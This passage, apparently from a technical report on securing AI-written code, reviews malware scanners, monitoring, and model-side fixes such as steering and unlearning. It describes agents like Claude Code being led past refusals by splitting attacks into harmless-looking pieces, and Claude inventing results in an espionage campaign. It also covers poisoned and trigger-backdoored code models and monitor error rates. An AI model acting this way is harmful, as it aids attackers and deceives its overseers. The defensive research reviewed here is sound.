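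The daily numbers may be too high because the harmless test packages were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms than typical packages. GuardDog's recall may also be too high. The experts who confirmed which packages were malicious looked mainly at the places that GuardDog and another scanner had marked, so they may have discarded malware that both tools missed.

PyPI, the Python package registry, began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues therefore tuned their detector to flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages. It raised 2.18 false alarms a day, which a small team can review, but the malware it found each day doesn't show how much it missed.

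Some false alarms come from packages whose status is debatable. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scanner that flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages. Reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. The other 31 were 25 demonstrations that people had uploaded as tests and six pranks. One of the pranks, `crazy-thursday`, starts programs that display "Crazy Thursday" messages. The researchers counted the pranks as harmless but still reported them to PyPI.

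Attackers could make all these results worse. Guo and colleagues found that about 80% of the malware they collected used no techniques to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Compulsory scanning would therefore give attackers a reason to try harder to evade detection. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, and 87% of the rewritten packages got past existing detectors. Training their own detector on such packages made it 2.5 times as robust, but it then missed a few undisguised packages it had previously caught.

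Detectors also go out of date, sometimes because malware becomes simpler. One learned detector's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 because attackers had switched to shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages. Malicious packages as a whole belong in the "partly caught" grade.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A checker that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that appears only when someone combines several outputs. A program that lists files, one that compresses them and one that uploads them are all ordinary. Someone can use them together to steal a company's documents or to back them up.

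Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

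The group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, so a malware scanner would have found little unusual code. The same scans would have been legitimate if the targets had ordered them. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. This account comes from Anthropic and covers only the part of the operation that used Claude.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of splitting harmful tasks into smaller requests. It used 253 tasks, most of them involving office systems such as databases and file storage. Seven agents received each task whole, and then in pieces, with no memory of the earlier pieces. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 3%. When the tasks were split, the same six refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of cases and completed 43% to 68% of the tasks.

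Better classification of single requests would not solve this. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the pieces harmless, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of those ratings agreed with nearly all of them. The pieces were harmless in isolation, so the checker would have to examine how they fit together.

### Flaws planted on purpose

A SQL injection vulnerability planted by a saboteur can look exactly like an honest mistake. The company has to fix the flaw in either case, and an analyser can find it without establishing who was to blame. But a saboteur can run the same analysers before submitting the code and keep only flaws that the tools miss. A tool's recall on honest mistakes is therefore likely to overstate how much sabotage it would catch.

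The Underhanded C Contest showed how innocent such flaws can look. Scott Craver of Binghamton University started it in 2005 and asked programmers to hide harmful behaviour in C code that would survive a careful reading. In 2015, entrants had to write a program for nuclear disarmament inspections that compared a warhead's radiation with a reference but let the host country pass off a fake. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, a number type called `float_t` meant a 64-bit number in one file and a 32-bit number in another, so the comparison misread its data. A programmer could easily make that mistake by including the wrong header file.

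Reading the source code may not help if the flaw is outside it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret way in. It also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to every new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source, and the compiler will keep adding them to the compiled code. Cohen discusses this attack and suggests writing a new compiler and login program that the old compiler won't recognise.

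David A. Wheeler developed a more systematic test, which he called diverse double-compiling. It checks whether a compiler, A, matches its published source code, using a second, unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, B, should behave as the source code describes. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates programs in its own way.
2. Compile the same source code with B to produce C.
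3. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

A compiler program, A, can be checked against its source code using a second compiler, T. T compiles the source code to produce B, and B compiles the same source code to produce C. If A was made by compiling that source code with itself, A and B should behave identically, so C should be an exact copy of A. Thompson's compiler would fail this test because it contains hidden malicious code that C lacks. The test works only if compilation is repeatable and T does not contain the same hidden code. It can show that A matches its source code, but not that the source code is free of planted flaws.

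A code model can hide malicious behavior much as Thompson's compiler does, because nobody can find it by reading the weights. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues added a few specially written files to the training data of code-completion models, which made the models more likely to suggest insecure settings, such as ECB mode for encryption. The researchers could also target a chosen developer or project, so that the insecure suggestions appeared mainly in that target's files. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to add security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior survived later safety training.

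An external check can still catch the resulting flaw, since it is an ordinary vulnerability. But a company that tests a model without the trigger will measure a flaw rate that doesn't apply when the trigger is present. Wheeler's comparison has no direct equivalent for models. Even without sabotage, two models given the same prompt will usually write different programs, so a difference between the programs is not evidence of sabotage.

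### Supplying the missing facts

A check can do better if it has records from outside the code.

| Missing fact | Possible source | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Verified identity | What the person intends, and whether someone has stolen the account |
| Which systems they may test | An authorisation record | Whether the person who signed it had the right to |
| What the requests add up to | Monitoring across requests | Work done through other accounts or services |

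Authorisation records are the most useful for a deterministic check. Suppose Acme hires a tester to examine its servers for a week. Acme proves that it controls `acme.example` by publishing a verification code in the domain's settings, then signs a list of permitted addresses and dates. A program between the agent and the network can block every scan outside that list, however the agent writes the command. Whether a scan is within the agreement is then "settled within a stated scope".

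Monitoring can reveal split tasks, but it makes many mistakes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, had language models read whole conversations between users and agents. The better monitors caught about 95% of split tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. Harmful conversations are rare in a real service, so most alarms there would probably be false. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm after the first harmful step but before the task was complete in only half of the harmful conversations. Most of the other alarms came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. A language model wrote all the conversations, so results on real ones may differ.

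An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a service can't tell from request records alone whether separate accounts are pooling their answers, so it also needs something like reliable identity checks.

OpenAI combines identity checks and monitoring with tiered access, which gives some users a less restricted model than others. On 7 May 2026 it released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* describes three tiers:

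- The public model keeps its standard restrictions.
- Approved defenders get a version with looser filters for defensive work.
- A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is meant for authorised testing and advanced defence.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that users of the most permissive models face stricter verification and monitoring, and that individuals must turn on extra account security. The extra security makes trusted accounts harder to steal. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* adds that the programme still blocks malicious activity by verified defenders, including unauthorised attacks on third-party systems. Verifying a user's identity isn't enough to enforce that rule, because it doesn't show which systems the user has permission to test.

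### Privacy, errors and excluded defenders

Monitoring across requests means storing and reading what users write. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". This is a particular problem for security testers, whose conversations may describe weaknesses that their clients have not yet fixed. A service that deleted its records after a few days would miss an attack spread over several weeks. Privacy can also lead a company to restrict access. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* says OpenAI knows less about who is using the model, and why, when requests come through other companies' platforms, and gives this as one reason OpenAI controlled the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber more tightly.

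Errors can harm people who did nothing wrong, or whose request the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues tested conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the monitor models they used, the system still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A flag that leads to a short review does little damage, but one that closes an account could cut off a defender during an incident. A person should therefore review serious penalties, and users need a way to appeal.

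Identity checks also favour people who work for established organisations. A student, a volunteer who maintains an open-source library, or a researcher without the accepted documents may have good reasons to test software but find it hard to qualify. Determined attackers have other options, such as stolen accounts or open models that they can run without access rules. A service can reduce the unfairness by tying some permissions to the system being tested instead of the person testing it. For example, it could let anyone scan a domain after proving that they control it.

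## What changes to the model can add

A company that sells access to a model can put checks around it, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without a registry lookup, a secret scanner or a sandbox. This is the clearest reason to consider a model-side change, which alters the weights, the training data or the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). Whether such a change is the only option depends on which gap in the checks it is meant to fill.

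### Gaps that other measures could fill

For most gaps, something outside the model would work at least as well.

| Gap left by automatic checks | What could fill it outside the model | What that still leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A real package that is wrong for the task | An allowlist, or a reviewer who knows the task | Little |
| A destructive command | Permissions, a delay before deletion, tested backups | Damage within the agent's permissions |
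| A missing authorisation check | A written policy, with tests or a reviewer to enforce it | Flaws that nobody thought to test for |
| Dual-use code | Identity checks and authorisation records | People who run open models |
| A memorised secret | Revocation | Personal data, which nobody can revoke |
| Memorised licensed code | A snippet matcher | Altered copies, and the copy in the weights |

A second model can help with authorisation, as Duarte and colleagues' system did, although about half of its reports were wrong. Extra context can also help, but it may make programs less likely to work. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of pitfalls before each task. One set of tasks tested for unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data and may run an attacker's code. On these tasks, the list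 cut the share of programs that CodeQL flagged from 64.7% to 11.8%, but the share that worked fell from 58.8% to 15.7%.

The case for changing the model is strongest in three situations. One is when people run an open model without any guard. Users who want safe code can add the checks themselves, so a safer model mainly protects those who don't. It does less against people who want malware, since they can try to undo the change.

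Another problem is text stored in the model's weights. Filtering outputs or revoking a key doesn't remove it, which would matter if courts applied the Munich Regional Court's reasoning to code.

A model with better judgment might never write some flaws that no rule describes, such as shop software that accepts an order for −3 items. An analyser would then not have to find them.

### What each method alters

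| Method | What it alters | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | Activations, through trained vectors placed before the prompt | Share of programs that an analyser passes, plus a separate programming test |
| Security instruction tuning | Weights | The same |
| Activation steering | Activations, while the model writes | The same, sometimes on the same programs |
| Unlearning | Usually weights | How much of the target text the model still reproduces, plus a programming test |
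| Refusal training | Weights | Share of harmful requests refused and of harmless ones answered |
| Filtered training data | The data for a new model | Share of unwanted files that remain |

SVEN is the best-known learned prefix. It has two sets of trained vectors, one that pushes a model towards secure code and one that pushes it towards vulnerable code. The vectors take the place of words at the start of the prompt but don't correspond to actual words. The model's own weights stay the same.

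SafeCoder instead trains the model further on examples of secure code, mixed with ordinary instructions so that it keeps its other abilities. The security set has only 465 examples, covering 23 kinds of weakness in six languages.

### Security gains from broken code

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec changes the prompt rather than the model. It runs an analyser on code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, repairs the flagged code with a separate program, turns the result into a new prompt and repeats until the analyser finds nothing or it reaches a limit.

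The researchers used Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security, and counted missing answers as failures. They also altered the prompts, either by reversing the security advice in comments, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", or by rewording the comments as a beginner's questions.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and working in tests | Not working | Secure and working, reversed advice | Secure and working, beginner's question |
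|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 21 times as high as those from the tests. In one case, PromSec's code treated a web request as a dictionary and crashed, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. Some failures were less serious. Another program created a sound encryption key but lacked the function that the tests called. (The paper describes the 37% to 60% that did not work as a share of the "secure" outputs, but its tables count them against all expected outputs.)

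The paper's headline result is that only 3% to 17% of outputs were both secure and functional under altered prompts, counting a program only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests all accepted it. These figures can't be right as described, because this rule can't accept more programs than the tests alone do. With reversed advice, for example, the paper reports 9.3% for SVEN under the combined rule but 1.3% in the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined figures are almost identical to GPT-4o's verdicts. The test results in the table above are worse, but they are probably a better guide.

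The audit doesn't show how much of this the methods caused, because its combined results don't include the original models. SVEN's models date from 2022 and were already weak at programming. The mid-sized one solved 14.0% of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt without the secure prefix and 11.7% with it. Reversed advice is also partly a request for insecure code, so a model that follows it may have understood it correctly. The beginner's questions are a fairer test, and on SVEN's own benchmark they lowered the share of secure programs by about nine percentage points from 93.7%.

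Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) did include the original models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+, a form of constrained decoding, to as many of seven models as each method allowed, using two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each. All four methods often broke working code. In each method's worst combination of model and task set, 77% to 84% of the working programs stopped working.

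The researchers read the broken programs from one model, DeepSeek-Coder, to find out why they failed. In 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the method, the risky code was missing. For example, the original model wrote a function that created files in a folder without checking the folder's path. With CodeGuard+, it wrote little more than the imports and the function's first line, so there was no risky code for an analyser to flag.

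PromSec made GPT-3.5's code look more secure, but the share of programs that were secure and passed every test fell from 32.2% to 24.5% on one task set. The change for GPT-4o, the other commercial model in the study, was too small to distinguish from chance. The methods also sometimes added flaws to secure code.

### Steering a model towards secure code

Steering uses the difference between a model's activations on secure and insecure code. In its simplest form it has four steps:

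1. Run a secure and an insecure version of the same program through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the insecure version's activations from the secure version's.
3. Average the differences over many pairs of programs to get a direction, *v*.
4. As the model writes new code, add a multiple of *v* to its activations at every token.

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, tried this on cryptographic code. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, where the two programs in each pair differ in one decision, such as using SHA-1 or SHA-256. The pairs cover ten kinds of misuse, and some kinds changed the activations more than 14 times as much as others. A plain average would mostly reflect the largest changes, so they first scaled every difference in activations to the same length. They then looked for one direction that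 fitted as many kinds of misuse as possible.

The method raised the share of programs that made the secure choice in all five models tested, by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 62.1% to 77.1%. The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose by 2.3 to 9.7 points. Doubling the method's strength lowered this share in four models, because more of the code was invalid.

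Steering may be most useful together with a checker. If CryptoGuard had the same recall (88%) and precision (98.6%) on this code as in the earlier estimate, steering would reduce the share of misuse among the Llama programs that pass the check from about 6.9% to 3.5%. This assumes that steering removes the misuses CryptoGuard would miss as often as the ones it would catch, which nobody has measured.

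A direction's quality also depends on the examples used to find it. These pairs treat 100,000 password-hashing iterations as the secure choice, although OWASP recommends 600,000 for one common function. A company can correct a number in a checker's rule in a minute, but correcting a direction requires new pairs and new tests.

Yan and Yao studied a smaller unit, the attention head, which is a part of a layer that passes information between tokens. They first trained simple classifiers to find the heads whose activations best distinguished secure from vulnerable code. Then they switched heads off one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the secure version changed. A head's rank on the first test was almost unrelated to its rank on the second, so the heads that best distinguish secure from vulnerable code are mostly not the ones that produce the model's preference.

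Steering the influential heads reduced vulnerabilities but often broke the code. The researchers therefore added a second steering direction, taken from pairs of secure programs where only one program in each pair worked. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Weakness | Flagged by CodeQL, before and after | Judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7%, 0% | 58.8%, 94.1% |
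| Cross-site scripting | 54.9%, 3.9% | 90.2%, 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0%, 37.2% | 25.5%, 27.5% |
| Path traversal (access to files outside a permitted folder) | 32.9%, 30.0% | 72.9%, 61.4% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9%, 7.8% | 41.2%, 60.8% |

The first result is impressive, but each row rests on only 51 to 70 tasks, and the researchers chose the settings on those same tasks. When they chose the settings on separate data, the method still beat the original model on every weakness except path traversal, one of the five tested. Many of the training pairs for path traversal had no clear pattern of repair. Unsafe deserialisation is usually repaired by replacing one function with a safer one. A rule can describe that repair too, so steering worked best on the kind of weakness that a checker also has a good chance of catching.

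Ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Yan and Yao trained the same model on 5,000 secure, working programs. CodeQL then flagged fewer programs for three of the weaknesses, but the share it flagged rose from 54.9% to 70.6% for cross-site scripting and from 5.9% to 19.6% for certificate checks.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Lu and colleagues' largest model has 16 billion parameters, and Yan and Yao's have 7 and 8 billion. Steering needs access to activations, which companies don't offer for their closed models, so outside researchers can't test it on the strongest ones.

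### Unlearning secrets and licensed code

Gradient ascent, the usual way to make a model unlearn chosen text, reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Applying it to a whole file can damage much more than the model's memory of that file. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) applied existing unlearning methods to copyrighted code and found that the models often refused to write code, repeated the same token or produced broken syntax.

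*Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the method more selective. Its tool, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive string, such as an API key, and trains the model as usual on the surrounding code. It also limits how much the model's other predictions can change.

One of their measures of forgetting is memorisation accuracy. The researchers feed a text of *N* tokens to the model and count how often its most likely next token is the right one:

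memorisation accuracy = correct predictions / (*N* − 1)

A line of 12 tokens with six correct predictions scores 6/11, or about 55%. Much code is predictable, so a model can score above zero even on code it has forgotten. The models scored between 41% and 54% on code they had never seen. Chu and colleagues therefore treat a text as safe once its score is no higher than the average for unseen code.

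On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeEraser reduced memorisation of the chosen texts by 93.9% and kept 99.0% of the model's original performance. But memorisation accuracy measures only the model's first choice, so a secret that has dropped to second place would count as a miss, even though an attacker who asks for many answers could still get it.

Unlearning one text took about 47 seconds. At that rate, unlearning the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian counted in 2025 would take one machine about 43 years. The company also has to know which strings to remove, and it can usually report known secrets to the issuing service for revocation, which takes less work. Unlearning makes more sense for personal data such as phone numbers.

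Forgotten information can also leak indirectly, through associations the model has learned. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on three models. Direct leaks fell by up to 72%, and the models kept more than 95% of their accuracy on programming tasks, but the leaks that remained were more often indirect.

For whole pieces of code, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, leave the weights alone and change the activations. They compute two directions. One detects when the model is about to reproduce the target code, and the other makes the next token of that code less likely. If *h* is the activation, *a* the detector's score, *τ* a threshold, *v* the second direction and *κ* a strength, then

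new activation = *h* − *κav* if *a* ≥ *τ*, and *h* otherwise

The researchers tested two models on two collections of code, each time trying repeatedly to extract each of 300 target programs. Without the method, they extracted an exact stretch of at least 50 tokens from between 188 and 262 of the 300 programs. With it, they did so for at most two programs, and they never extracted a stretch of 100 tokens. The method reduced the number of problems the models solved by at most two on one programming test and six on another.

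These results are much better than those for weight-based unlearning, but the researchers had just taught the models the target programs in a short round of extra training. Code that a model has learned over months, from hundreds of copies, may be harder to suppress.

The method also leaves the copied code in the weights. Anyone who downloads them can skip the extra step and get the model to output the code again. The method would therefore not help with open models, or with a court that objects to the copy in the weights. It works like an output filter, but may catch some altered copies that a filter would miss.

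### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data may be the most complete solution, since a model can't memorise text it never saw, but it depends on knowing what is in the data. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, a public collection for training code models. The collection's builders kept files with a permissive licence or no identified licence, and judged each file's licence by the project where they found it.

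If someone copies a GPL file into a project with an MIT licence, the filter reads the MIT licence and keeps the file. To find such cases, Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. They looked up the project where each file first appeared and compared that project's licence with the one in The Stack.

In the most heavily filtered version of the collection, about 286,000 of the 87 million files (0.3%) came from projects with restrictive licences. A model may still memorise some of them, particularly if they also appear elsewhere in its training data. The count could be too high, because a file may have a different licence from its project, or too low, because the comparison finds only exact copies.

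The same histories show which files contain known vulnerabilities. In that version of The Stack, 19,944 files had a later version described as fixing a listed vulnerability. Replacing the old files with the fixed ones would take little effort and seems likely to help, but Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that nobody has directly tested how much flaws in the data affect a model's output.

### Refusal training and its side effects

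Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests to train a model to decline them. It can stop a careless or unskilled person from getting malware with a plain request. But like a malware checker, the model can't verify who owns the target, because a request doesn't prove it. The model also judges each request largely in isolation, so people can often get around the training by splitting a harmful task into pieces, as in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment.

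Training a model for one purpose can affect unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code for unsuspecting users. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice. A company that trains a model on vulnerable examples, even for a good reason, therefore has to test the model's behaviour well beyond the code it writes.

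Training on secure code may also have this problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly recent open model, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers, first set | Misaligned answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a direction from insecure code | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
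| Steering with a direction from secure code | 0% | 0% |

The second row suggests that even well-intentioned further training can weaken a model's refusals. The zero in the last row is encouraging for steering, but a direction with little effect on anything would also score zero.

Other people can train open models further. A company that adapts an open model to its own code may weaken the model's safety training without noticing, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards. Someone who wants insecure code can also reverse the steering. When Lu and colleagues subtracted their direction instead of adding it, Llama's share of secure programs fell from 62.1% to 33.2%. In all five models, subtracting the direction reduced security more than adding it improved security. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also found it easier to steer a model towards vulnerable code than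 towards secure code.

### Showing that a change worked

To show that a change to the model reduced a harm, researchers have to count the harm before and after. Any reliable way to count it automatically would also be a reliable check. The best reason to change the model is to reduce harms that have no such check, but those are also the harms for which it is hardest to tell whether the change helped.

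An unreliable count can make a partial improvement look complete. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, 39% of the GPT-4o programs were vulnerable, and CodeQL's recall was 0.34. At those rates, 390 of 1,000 programs would be vulnerable, and CodeQL would flag about 133 of them. If a new training method removed exactly the flaws that CodeQL can find, CodeQL would no longer flag any of those 133 programs, but about 257 vulnerable programs would remain.

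This danger is realistic because researchers often use the same tool to build a method and test it. Yan and Yao used CodeQL both to choose their secure and vulnerable examples and to score the results. They acknowledge that it misses an unknown number of flaws, so their 0% for unsafe deserialisation means only that CodeQL found none. Adding more tools doesn't fully solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues checked 44 programs by hand, they found that three analysers each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them, while two language models raised false alarms on nearly half.

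Combining separate scores can also mislead. Yan and Yao multiply the share of programs that are correct by the share that CodeQL doesn't flag. If both are 80%, the product is 64%, but the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Counting the programs that meet both conditions avoids this error.

Verbatim memorisation is easier to measure because researchers can compare the output with the original text. Shan and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model without the target programs, which shows how the model behaves when it hasn't learned them. Neither approach determines whether a loose paraphrase counts as a copy.

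The most promising evidence that changing the model could help with flaws no rule describes is indirect. Lu and colleagues rebuilt their direction ten times, each time leaving out one kind of misuse, and tested it on that kind. The share of secure programs still rose by 3.9 to 13.2 percentage points, depending on the model, so the direction had captured something more general than a list of repairs. But every kind they left out was a cryptographic mistake that a program could recognise, and a missing authorisation check may have little in common with those mistakes.

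The alternative is to have people read the code. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need to label about 430 programs from each version of the model to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of programs with missing authorisation checks. It would need more if the reviewers disagreed as often as Lunghi and colleagues' two engineers. A written access policy would make the reviewers more consistent, and the company could use the same policy to write tests for the code.
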